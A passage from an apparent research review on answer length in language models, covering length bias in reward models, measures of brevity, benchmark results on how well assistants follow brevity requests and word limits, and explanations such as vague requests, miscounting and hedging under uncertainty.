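| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test answers, and differ only in the starting model. The test doesn't involve the starting model, so any score based on those answers must be the same in every row, even if the testers knew the true quality of each answer.

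The proof is sound, but it counts any change in confidence as a side effect, even a welcome one, so a correction that made an assistant briefer and less overconfident wouldn't qualify as a full success. The result also doesn't cover tests that score the trained assistant's own answers, such as length-controlled AlpacaEval. These tests can detect a drop in quality, but a single win rate doesn't show whether the assistant became more confident or more flattering.

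Lamparth and colleagues recommend training assistants on both the corrected and uncorrected reward, starting from at least two models, and comparing the length, confidence, flattery and accuracy of their answers. Selecting the highest-scoring of many sampled answers is a substitute for training that takes less compute. When they selected answers this way using the post-hoc calibration that had nearly eliminated the overall correlation between length and reward, length-controlled win rates fell for two of the five reward models and rose for two others.

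They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it. The results for the rescaled reward have the same gap. Li and colleagues report higher scores and short answers in chat, and better accuracy in mathematics, but they don't report how confident their assistants sounded or how often the assistants answered open factual questions correctly.

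## How far assistants shorten their answers when asked

An assistant that training has made wordy may still write briefly when a user asks it to. Researchers use several measures of how much assistants shorten their answers, and different measures can rank the same assistants in opposite orders.

### Three measures of brevity

If an assistant's default answer has length L₀ and its answer after a brevity request has length L₁, the proportional cut is 1 − L₁/L₀. If the request states a limit M, an evaluator can also report the share of answers with L₁ ≤ M. The excess is max(0, L₁ − B), where B is the length of the shortest sufficient answer.

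In an invented example, three assistants answer the same question. The user asks for at most 100 words, and the shortest sufficient answer takes 60.

| Assistant | Default length | Length after request | Cut | Within 100 words? | Excess over 60 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 80 | 60% | Yes | 20 |
| B | 400 | 160 | 60% | No | 100 |
| C | 90 | 75 | 17% | Yes | 15 |

Assistants A and B both cut their answers by 60 percent, but B's shortened answers are still twice as long as A's and exceed the length limit. Assistant C makes by far the smallest cut but comes closest to the minimal answer, because its answers had little excess text. Ranking assistants by the percentage they cut therefore favors those that started out wordy.

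The proportional cut is popular because it requires only two sets of answers and no judgment about how long they should be. Obedience is easy to check, but an answer of 101 words fails a 100-word limit just as one of 300 does. Excess comes closest to what a user cares about, but it requires a minimal answer written for every prompt. None of the three measures detects answers that are too short. A useless 10-word reply to the question above would score well on all of them, so a test of brevity also needs a check on quality.

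The measured reduction also depends on how it is averaged. If an assistant cuts one answer from 1,000 words to 400 and leaves a 20-word answer alone, its total text falls by 59 percent, but the average cut per answer is 30 percent. Most of the studies below compare totals or average lengths, which give long answers more weight.

### Default answers to simple requests

The best measurements of excess length are of models' default answers. YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, has 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough. Of these, 126 are factual questions and 118 ask for a single line of code or a single command. The other 60 are nearly empty messages such as "42" or "fix this", for which the minimal answer is a brief acknowledgment or a request for clarification. The researchers calculated each model's median excess in characters for each category, then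 averaged the three medians. They excluded hidden reasoning and formatting marks.

They tested 76 models, counting some twice, with reasoning switched on and off. The table gives the results for eight.

| Model | Unclear message | Factual question | One line of code | Average excess (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
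| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79 | 63 | 616 | 253 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy model, with an excess of about four words. The median model's excess was about 45 words, and that of GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, was roughly 240. OpenAI had described the first ChatGPT, built on a GPT-3.5 model, as verbose, so a model once considered wordy may now seem terse by comparison, at least on easy questions.

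Models also differ in where they put the extra words. GPT-5 added almost nothing to factual answers but wrote at length when a message was unclear. GPT-4 Turbo responded fairly briefly to unclear messages but surrounded one-line commands with explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the Git command that shows the status of a project, it gave the command, a list of what it displays, sample output and several variations.

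Borisov and colleagues report that newer models tend to be slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21 between release date and excess among the 57 models whose dates they had. This is weak evidence of a trend, because release date would account for only about 4 percent of the variation, and a correlation at least this far from zero would arise about one time in nine even if the two were unrelated. Individual developers have moved in both directions. OpenAI's average excess rose from 51 characters with GPT-4 to 253 with GPT-4 Turbo, and had fallen to 87 by GPT-5.2. GLM-4.7 had an excess of 66 characters, less than a twentieth of GLM-4.5's.

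Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on the length of the visible answer. It made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5, halved DeepSeek-V3.2's excess length and tripled Qwen-Plus's.

YapBench doesn't measure how assistants respond to requests for brevity, because its prompts don't include any. The closest they come is wording such as "Python one-liner." Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have given only the Git command if the prompt had said "command only". The researchers also ran the models without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, so people using the same models in a chat app may see shorter or longer answers. The published results end with models from around the start of 2026, but the researchers maintain a live leaderboard for later releases.

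### Requests in words

In *BenchOverflow*, a study of prompts that draw out extremely long answers, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) also tested the effect of asking for brevity. They had nine models answer 100 ordinary prompts from OpenAssistant's public conversations, four times per prompt. They then repeated the test, adding only a reminder to "provide a concise, precise response without unnecessary elaboration". An AI judge rated whether each reply answered the prompt fully, partially or not at all.

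| Model | Tokens, no reminder | Tokens with reminder | Cut | Full answers, no reminder | Full answers with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 29% | 93% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 64% | 90% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 465 | 150 | 68% | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 | 152 | 88% | 86% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 92% | 93% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 | 70 | 93% | 78% | 33% |

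Every model shortened its answers, and eight of the nine cut them by more than 60 percent. The percentage cut is again a poor guide to how much the user would have to read. Qwen3-8B cut its answers by a far larger percentage than Claude Sonnet did, but its answers were still longer.

The 29 percent cut for GPT-5, the apparent exception, is poor evidence that the model resists requests for brevity. Feiglin and colleagues used the token counts that each company reported, which may include hidden reasoning. If 1,200 of GPT-5's tokens were reasoning in both conditions, for example, its visible answers would have fallen from 733 tokens to 165, a cut of 77 percent. YapBench, which excluded reasoning, found that GPT-5's answers were close to the minimum length on factual questions and one-line code.

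The reminder also made most models' answers less complete. The judge rated 93 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies as full answers without the reminder, but only 55 percent with it, and nearly all the rest as partial answers. The prompt had asked the model to leave out only unnecessary elaboration, so Gemini apparently often cut too much. Some of the drop may reflect the judge's own standards, since AI judges tend to favor fuller answers, although the researchers compared 100 of its ratings with people's and found high agreement.

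Even with an average of 51 tokens, some answers may have left out things the user needed while others kept things nobody wanted. The standard deviation of Gemini's answer lengths was 62 tokens, larger than the average, so a few answers must have been several times as long as the rest. Without a minimal answer to each prompt for comparison, there is no way to tell how many were still too long. An earlier study by Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025), cited by Borisov and colleagues, found that on some tasks about half of GPT-4's answers were wordier than necessary despite explicit instructions to be concise.

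The reminder to be concise also worked, less reliably, on prompts designed to produce huge outputs, such as a request for 1,200 trivia questions. Without it, the assistant sometimes apologized that the full task would take too long, offered a short version, and then wrote several thousand tokens. With it, the apology sometimes remained, but the answer was short. The reminder had less effect on other prompts, such as one for a table of the numbers from 1 to 10,000 written out as words. But a prompt that asks for both 10,000 entries and a concise response contradicts itself, so a long answer isn't clearly a failure to follow instructions.

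Results from small open models vary more. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, from 2023 and 2024, on 330 questions, with and without an instruction to answer briefly. The instruction reduced the total number of tokens by 45.3 percent overall, but by 17.5 percent for Mistral-7B and 68.4 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. These percentages don't measure how readily each model shortens its answers, because the instruction asked for a complete answer within about 200 words and so called for larger cuts from models that wrote more by default.

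The 200-word limit could even make answers longer. On mathematics questions, Mistral-7B's average rose from 183 tokens to 260, which is close to 200 words at the usual rate of about three words to four tokens, so the limit apparently acted as a target. Alyosify and colleagues had combined the instruction with a mechanism that encourages the model to stop, but that mechanism can only end an answer early, so the instruction must have caused the increase.

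The instruction reduced quality only slightly. An AI judge's average score fell from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10, and the share of answers it considered incomplete rose from 14.7 to 22.0 percent. When the researchers instead cut the models' ordinary answers to a similar length, the score fell to 6.46. A model asked to be brief before it starts can plan a shorter answer, whereas cutting a long answer removes whatever comes last.

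### Word limits

A numerical limit removes most of the uncertainty about what the user wants, but in 2024 leading models often exceeded such limits. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found this by adding word limits to AlpacaEval's prompts. The paper also reports how often the models' answers exceeded the same limits when the prompts didn't state them, which shows how much difference stating them made.

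| Model | Over the limit when not told it | Over the limit when told it | Average words when not told | Average words when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 91.1% | 46.1% | 324 | 182 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 219 | 183 |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 223 | 158 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.2% | 10.2% | 302 | 154 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.6% | 7.0% | 303 | 145 |

Under length limits, GPT-4 Turbo cut its answers by 44 percent, compared with 16 percent for Claude 3 Opus, but still exceeded the limit more often because its original answers were much longer. A later version, from April 2024, did slightly worse, exceeding the limit 49.3 percent of the time.

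Of these models, Llama 3 8B was the worst at answering the questions but the best at keeping to the limits, so keeping to them didn't depend on general ability. The Llama models' averages suggest that they tended to write somewhat less than the limit allowed, whereas GPT-4 Turbo may often have written close to the limit and gone slightly over. The violation rate counts slight and large overshoots alike. It may also be somewhat too high, because the word-counting program splits contractions such as "don't" into two words.

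The same researchers found that a fairly small amount of training can greatly reduce the problem. They added length limits to the prompts from 3,200 human comparisons, producing 5,954 more comparisons. In some of these, the answer people had originally preferred lost because it was too long. Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit 65.8 percent of the time after ordinary direct preference optimization and 7.1 percent of the time when training included the new comparisons. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its original length, the ordinary model exceeded nearly all the limits, while the model trained on the new comparisons exceeded fewer than 10 percent.

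Training on length limits taught the model to follow them but did not make it briefer by default. When the prompt set no limit, it averaged 220 words, slightly more than the ordinary model's 211.

By 2026, some models could always keep to a generous word limit. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to critique photographs posted on Reddit for feedback. The main prompt asked for "a focused critique in 50–150 words", and each model wrote 3,681 critiques. A second prompt set the same range and also listed aspects of a photograph to consider.

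| Model | Average words, main prompt | In range, main prompt | In range, with list of aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 116 | 100% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 101 | 100% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 122 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 119 | 98.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 112 | 91.3% | 81.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 129 | 86.8% | 33.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 150 | 49.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 151 | 47.9% | 48.8% |
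| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 143 | 46.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.5 stayed well under the limit, with a longest critique of 141 words. Three of the small models exceeded it more than half the time. Every critique outside the range was too long, and the averages understate the overshoot because the researchers cut off all answers at 200 tokens. LLaVA-1.6 ended 92 percent of its critiques without final punctuation, a sign that they had been cut off.

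Some models kept to the requested length range less often when the prompt also asked for more content. InternVL3-8B's compliance fell from 86.8 to 33.5 percent when the prompt listed aspects to consider, although two of the seven models tested with both prompts complied more often, one slightly and the other considerably. A user who writes "in under 150 words, cover composition, lighting, color and mood" is asking for both brevity and coverage, and a model that exceeds the limit may do so because it is covering all four topics.

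The range of 50 to 150 words is wide, so a model can stay within it every time without controlling length precisely. Perfect compliance is still good evidence that the best models can keep to a word limit. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested seven of the models with ranges of 30–60 and 20–45 words. Gemma 4 averaged 49 and 37 words, about two-thirds of the way up each range, as it had with the wider one. LLaVA-1.6 averaged 118 and 97 words, about twice the maximum each time.

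Even when the models stayed within the requested range, they weren't as brief as people. The human critiques averaged 54 words, less than half as many as GPT-5.5's. The prompt allowed up to 150 words, so GPT-5.5 was following its instructions, but an assistant can stay within a limit and still write more than is needed. Even when held to 30–60 words, the models still mentioned most aspects of the photographs much more often than people did. Gemma 4 discussed composition in 94 percent of its critiques, compared with 48 percent for people. It shortened its critiques mainly by saying less about each point, whereas a person would usually have picked one or two points.

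Four AI judges, which were not told the requested length, preferred the models' critiques to human ones less often when the models' critiques were shorter. On average, they chose GPT-5.5's critiques in 94 percent of pairs under the wider range and 86 percent under the range of 30–60 words. For Qwen3.5-397B, the figure fell from 75 to 58 percent. The shorter critiques may have been less useful to the photographer. But if a developer used such verdicts in training without showing the judge the requested length, the assistant would get lower scores for following the limit.

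### What developers offer

Developers can also control length in several ways, including through the system prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* notes that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 3 in 2024 told the model to give concise answers to very simple questions and thorough ones to complex or open-ended questions. The researchers knew of no systematic evaluation of how well such prompts worked.

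Programmers who build on OpenAI's models can control the default level of detail without changing the prompt, by setting a parameter called text.verbosity to low, medium or high. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI made medium the default and said that low was often a better starting point for concise responses. The three levels don't correspond to particular lengths, so the setting is more like a general request for brevity than a word limit. People who use ChatGPT directly have to ask for brevity in words.

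OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide for programmers, warns against broad instructions such as "Be concise". GPT-5.6 tends to write less by default than GPT-5.5 did, so an instruction that corrected the older model's wordiness can make the newer model's answers too short. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave many partial answers in *BenchOverflow*, which suggests that this risk is real. The guide recommends stating what a short answer must contain, such as the conclusion, the evidence for it, any important caveat and the next step. It also recommends telling the model to trim introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background first. Unlike "be brief" or "under 50 words", such an instruction specifies what to remove.

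The emphasis was different in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Feiglin and colleagues point out that this version sometimes favored longer answers that a user could use immediately. They suggest that this may be why GPT-5 so readily attempted requests for enormous outputs, though they didn't test the connection.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable public model, as more concise and direct by default than its predecessors, and again advises programmers to reconsider instructions like "be concise". The guide gives no answer lengths to support this description. None of the studies above tested GPT-6.2, and the newest commercial assistant they measured is GPT-5.5, on a single kind of writing task. Their results therefore can't show whether GPT-6.2 is better at following brevity requests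 or only briefer when nobody asks. Running YapBench's prompts on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2, with and without "be brief" added, would distinguish these possibilities. It would also measure how much unneeded text remains after a request, which proportional cuts and compliance rates can't show.

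## Vague requests, miscounting and inability

When an assistant writes too much after a user asks for brevity, it may have taken "brief" to allow more than the user had in mind. It may also have aimed for the right length but been unable to tell how long its own text was, or it may have been unable to write a good short answer to that question. If these failures explained all such verbosity, there would be no need to suppose that training had taught assistants to favor length.

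### Vague requests

"Be brief" sets no limit, so the assistant has to choose one. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for wordings that reliably produce short answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit how-to questions, such as "How to cook an omelette?", one concept at a time, for instance by adding a length limit. A program checked whether the model under test answered in fewer than 50 words. They told Gemini that the edits should make the model keep to a word count, but not what the count was. Gemini used the passes and failures to list which kinds of edits tended to work for each model and which didn't.

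The lists helped GPT-5 more than GPT-4o. On new questions, up to four successive edits brought GPT-5's answer under 50 words 33 percent of the time without the list and 86 percent of the time with it. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 30 to 49 percent.

The edits that worked with GPT-5 set a low word count (50 or fewer), limited the answer to one paragraph, or combined a vague word with a format, as in "a short paragraph". "Brief" or "concise" alone tended to fail. A limit of one sentence or one paragraph also worked better than a vague word with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An exact word count between 10 and 50 worked best with GPT-5 mini.

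According to the list for GPT-5, high word caps, such as 100 or 200 words, also often fail to constrain the model and may produce answers much like those with no limit. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5 ignores such caps, because the test requires fewer than 50 words, and a 90-word answer would fail it while obeying a 100-word cap. Similarly, according to the list for GPT-5 mini, the model tends to ignore a range of 50 to 75 words, but every answer in that range would have failed. Gemini also compiled the lists from prompts, edits and pass-or-fail labels, not from the answers, so its descriptions of the answers are guesses. GPT-5.5, a later model, always kept to a 150-word limit when critiquing photographs.

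Models do respond to vague requests such as "be brief". Feiglin and colleagues' reminder to be concise cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to about 40 words on average, and most people would call eighty words on how to cook an omelette brief. But a vague request lets the model choose the length, which may not be the one the user wanted. A request that gives a low number or a required form leaves it less to choose.

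Even when a vague request explains an overlong answer, length bias may also contribute. A model has to learn how long a "brief" answer should be, and a reward that favored longer answers could have taught it to make such answers too long.

### Losing count

A numerical limit removes the vagueness, but the assistant still has to track how much it has written. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including answering questions, summarizing documents and writing stories. The prompts asked for exactly, at most or at least a certain number of words (characters for Chinese), from 16 to 8,192.

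If d is the difference between the actual and requested lengths, divided by the requested length, an answer to an "exactly" prompt scores

S = 100 × e^(−2d) if it is too long, and S = 100 × e^(5d) if it is too short.

When a prompt asks for 100 words, a 115-word answer scores 74 and an 85-word answer scores 47. For "at most" prompts, any answer within the limit scores 100. The table gives average scores for five of the models.

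| Model | Exactly 16 | Exactly 128 | At most 16 | At most 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 97.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 98.4 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.5 | 74.3 | 90.5 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 55.4 | 52.8 | 71.0 |

Most models did much better with a maximum than with an exact target, as one would expect if they count poorly. A writer who can't count precisely will miss an exact target but can stay under a maximum by leaving a margin, as GPT-5.5 did in its photo critiques. Miscounting is therefore a weaker explanation for exceeding a maximum than for missing an exact target.

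Zhang and colleagues had each model add a word count to the end of its text to test whether it could report its own length accurately. Models tended to exceed short targets and underreport their word counts, and to fall short of long targets and overreport them. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instructions even when its text was a different length. These reports are consistent with miscounting, but a model might also write without counting and then report the requested length, in which case the false report would result from the failure rather than cause it.

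Better evidence comes from giving a model the correct count. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) first asked three small models to estimate the lengths of summaries they had written. The estimates were accurate for short texts and got worse as the texts grew. The researchers then paused the models after each sentence and inserted a running word count from an ordinary program. With targets of 100 to 400 words, this cut Qwen3-8B's average error from 61 words to 21 on summaries of government reports, and from 55 to 9 on biographies. The share of biographies within 10 words of the target rose from 9 to 74 percent, and quality scores barely changed.

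The running count also reminds the model of the target after each sentence. Inserting a reminder without a number would show how much of the improvement came from the counting. The method didn't always help. When the target was in tokens, Qwen3-4B's average error rose slightly on the reports and more on the biographies. On general questions, models sometimes reached the target length but gave worse answers. Still, the improvements with word targets were large, so miscounting probably causes much of the error in small models.

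A model can also keep count in its own text. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has it write a numbered marker before each word, counting down from the target to zero. The paper argues that language models can't reliably keep this count internally, so the markers record it in the text. Models that reason before replying can do something similar out of the user's sight. In the cases Zhang and colleagues examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode drafted an answer, counted the words and revised the draft. This helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones.

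Miscounting can't explain every miss, because counting errors should be smallest in short texts. With a limit of 16 words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode exceeded the limit by 69 percent on average, yet scored 84.7. If every answer had been 69 percent too long, the score would have been about 25. Most of its answers must therefore have been within the limit or close to it, while a few were several times too long, which is too far over for miscounting to explain.

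Random miscounting would make answers too short about as often as too long. Overshooting short targets and undershooting long ones looks more like a pull toward a habitual length.

### Teaching models to count

If miscounting were the main problem, teaching a model to count should make it follow length instructions better. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It trained them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for hitting a requested number of words. The formula is almost the same as Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward, but the target comes from the prompt. A program counts the words, so the reward is accurate, unlike the reward models that Cai and colleagues found to be at chance on length limits. LARFT adds a second exercise, in which the model sees a text it has just written, estimates its word count and learns from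 the correct answer. The table shows the average scores for exact targets on LIFEBench, which several members of the LARFT team helped create.

| Model | Before training | Length reward only | Length reward and counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

Across three benchmarks, LARFT beat the untrained models by an average of 20.92 points and beat training with the length reward alone by 4.59, so the length reward alone accounts for about 16 of the 21 points. These averages are only a rough summary because they combine two kinds of score with a reduction in average error.

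The researchers also trained the models to count without rewarding them for hitting the target. This training alone barely changed how well they followed length instructions. Llama 3.2 3B's score went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. But when the researchers then added the length reward, these models did about 4 points better on average than models trained on the reward alone.

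This result shows that a model can learn to follow length instructions much better without separate training in counting. The models had a capacity for controlling length that their earlier training hadn't developed. Miscounting may still have caused more than a quarter of the original failures, because training on the length reward may also have improved the models' ability to judge length.

### Predicting a length and meeting a target

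Other experiments suggest that models have some information about an answer's length before they start writing it. As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as the length of the coming answer.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, a probe that used only the model's state at the end of the prompt predicted the answer's length with an average error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. The model's answers to the same problem vary in length by about 35 tokens on the researchers' measure, so no prediction from the prompt could be perfect. The probe closed about two-thirds of the gap between the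 median guess and the best possible prediction from the prompt. A simpler formula that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median guess, so part of what the probe detects may be the kind of question.

Models are much worse at reporting this information. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) asked models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens before writing them. Models without fine-tuning did no better than chance, and fine-tuned ones did only slightly better. Probes did far better than either. Tokens are an awkward unit for this question, but the result suggests that a model's stated estimate is a poor guide to what its hidden states contain.

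A model's hidden states can be used to predict the length of its answer even if the model miscounts and can't keep to a limit, because predicting a habitual length is a different task from meeting a target. If a lecturer's talks on a familiar subject always last about 50 minutes, a colleague can predict the length from the title, and the lecturer may know it too. But to finish in 20 minutes, the lecturer has to choose what to leave out, watch the clock and stop.

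In the same way, the probe estimates the length T that a model usually writes for a prompt x, or roughly E[T | x]. To meet a limit of M words, the model must choose content that will fit, compare the n words it has written with M, and end the answer before n exceeds M. A probe could predict T accurately from the hidden state of a model that did none of these things. Merzouk and colleagues also had models count down from a given number to zero, and the probe for Llama was off by only about 5 tokens. Here the content determines the length, so the model never has to decide what to omit.

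A hidden state can also predict length without the model using the prediction. To test whether the information could affect writing, Merzouk and colleagues turned the probe's weights into a direction and pushed Llama's hidden states along it while the model solved the mathematics problems, a technique called steering. In one layer, pushing one way shortened the average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and pushing the other way lengthened it to 283. The steered text remained fairly fluent, but the researchers didn't check whether the solutions were still correct. They also didn't try random directions, which might have changed the length too. They acknowledge that the experiment shows how to control length from outside, but not that the model normally uses the estimate.

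Probes could help distinguish miscounting from other failures. Suppose researchers trained a probe to predict answer length on prompts with length limits, then gave the model a limit of 100 words. If the probe predicted 95 words before the model began writing and the answer ran to 115, the model probably lost count along the way. If the probe predicted 130, the model was heading for an overrun before it had any words to count.

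### Can the model write a good short answer?

An assistant could understand a request and count perfectly but still be unable to answer well in so few words. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that even a small model was more able to be brief than its ordinary answers suggested. The researchers recorded the hidden states of Phi-3 Mini for the same prompts with and without instructions such as "The answer should be brief". They averaged the differences to get a direction for conciseness, which they added to the hidden states as the model wrote.

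Stronger settings produced shorter answers. When asked for a movie plot involving a dream, fist fighting and a superpower, Phi-3 normally wrote 324 words. At half the strongest setting shown, it wrote 81. At the strongest, it wrote a thin plot that still covered the request, in one 23-word sentence about a girl who dreams of a superpower, fights a rival in the dream and saves her village.

Stolfo and colleagues then added explicit limits of one to five sentences to 200 prompts. Phi-3 stayed within the limit more often with steering than without, at all five limits. The steering strengthened the internal effect of a general request for brevity, but carried no information about the limit or how much Phi-3 had written. So in some cases where Phi-3 had exceeded the limit, it could write a short enough answer, but the instruction alone hadn't made it do so. The experiment doesn't show that Phi-3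 could count, because any push toward shorter text will keep more answers within a maximum length.

Writing a short answer is easier than writing a short and complete one. With Feiglin and colleagues' reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave incomplete answers. To answer a complicated question well in 50 words, a writer has to find the few points that matter most, and a model may be worse at this than at listing everything relevant. A model that doesn't reason before replying may also need the words to work out the answer, so a ten-word limit can make it get a mathematics problem wrong.

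If a model's long answer contains a good short one, the model was able to write the short answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's long reply to the request for a Git command included the command, so the model only had to stop there. This check is inconclusive for a long essay, because the first 50 words are usually an introduction rather than an answer.

### Which answers each explanation covers

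When a user writes "be brief", wanting 50 words, and gets 150, the vagueness of the request is a good explanation. The user can test this by asking for 50 words. If the answer shrinks to about 50, inability doesn't explain the longer answer. The same applies to a request for an ambiguous format, such as "Python one-liner".

If the user asks for at most 100 words and gets 115, the most likely cause is miscounting, especially in a small or older model. An error of 15 percent is well within the range Xiao and colleagues measured. Miscounting is less plausible when the limit is shorter, the overrun is larger, or the model nearly always errs by writing too much. A model that repeatedly exceeded a maximum by a little could stay within it by aiming for fewer words.

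If a user asks for a full explanation of a difficult proof in 100 words and gets 300, the assistant may be unable to write one that short, or the task may be impossible. Giving the same task to a skilled person or a stronger model would help to show which.

Vagueness, miscounting and inability don't explain why a model adds a summary when the user asked for "one line only". The request clearly specifies the form of the whole answer, and telling one line from six takes hardly any counting. If the first line answers the question, the model was also able to write a short answer, since it wrote one before adding the rest.

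## When the extra words serve a purpose

People who ask for brevity usually want the shortest answer that is correct and safe to act on, which may be longer than the answer they asked for. For example, most drivers who ask a mechanic for a yes or no on whether their car can make a long trip would want to hear, "Yes, but replace the front tires first." Similarly, an assistant might exceed the requested length because it is unsure of the answer, needs written steps to reach it, or has a correction or warning to give. In these cases, it has neither misunderstood the request nor added words out of habit.

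### Hedging under uncertainty

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) used the term "verbosity compensation" for replies that could be shorter without losing information, despite a prompt asking for a concise answer. They compared it to the way people hesitate when unsure. They told 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, to "generate as concisely as possible, use a single phrase if possible". Every reference answer had at most three words, and a reply counted as wordy if it had more than three tokens. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, where recall is the share of the reference answer that appears in the reply.

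| Questions about | Wordy replies | Recall, concise replies | Recall, wordy replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers (Qasper) | 31.8% | 70.2% | 43.9% |
| Several documents (LongBench) | 21.0% | 68.3% | 59.1% |
| Books and film scripts (NarrativeQA) | 50.4% | 63.5% | 44.6% |
| A fact buried among 30 documents (NQ30) | 28.8% | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 15.0% | 81.3% | 68.4% |

The 50.4 percent rate that Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-4 in their abstract is GPT-4o's rate on NarrativeQA alone. GPT-4o averaged 29.4 percent over the five datasets, and Llama 3 70B, the least wordy model, averaged 13.6 percent.

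Across all the models and datasets, recall was about 12 points lower when the reply was wordy. The real gap in accuracy may be larger, because longer replies have more chances to include the right words, which raises their recall. The wordiness didn't necessarily cause the errors, since a hard question can make a model both wordy and wrong. Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty directly. For open models, they measured how unpredictable the model's own words were, and for commercial models, how much its repeated answers differed. In all four models they checked this way, longer replies went with more uncertainty.

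This supports the idea that some extra words come from doubt, but not that they help the reader. When asked for the size of a dataset, one model answered "It is very large" instead of giving the number, 3,029. Another model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear. The list includes roughly the right animal, but the reader can't tell from it that the model was guessing.

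Zhang and colleagues themselves explain the extra length as a side effect of writing one token at a time, which doesn't involve a purpose either. On their account, when a model is unsure, no informative word stands out as the most likely way to begin, so it picks a safe one, such as a word from the question, and then has to add more words to complete the reply.

Hedges that express real uncertainty can be worth their length. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length in training, their model sounded more confident, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. But uncertainty seldom justifies a whole paragraph, since a hedge can be as short as the "probably" in "probably 3,029".

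### Working aloud

A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next token. It can therefore use written steps as scratch paper. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A model that writes "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" can then double the 9 to get her daily earnings, but if it has to begin with the answer, it must do both calculations before it writes anything.

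*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested how much of this writing a model needs by giving eight models the same questions under increasingly strict instructions. The loosest asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences. Others kept the steps but banned words such as "the" and "of", or allowed only nouns, main verbs, numbers and symbols. The strictest asked for a reply of at most 15 tokens, preferably just the answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for five of the models. The one labeled GPT-5.4 may be an older model, because the paper's list of model versions gives a GPT-5 release from August 2025.

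| Model | Full sentences | No function words | Nouns and verbs only | 15-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 95.6% | 93.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 38.5% |
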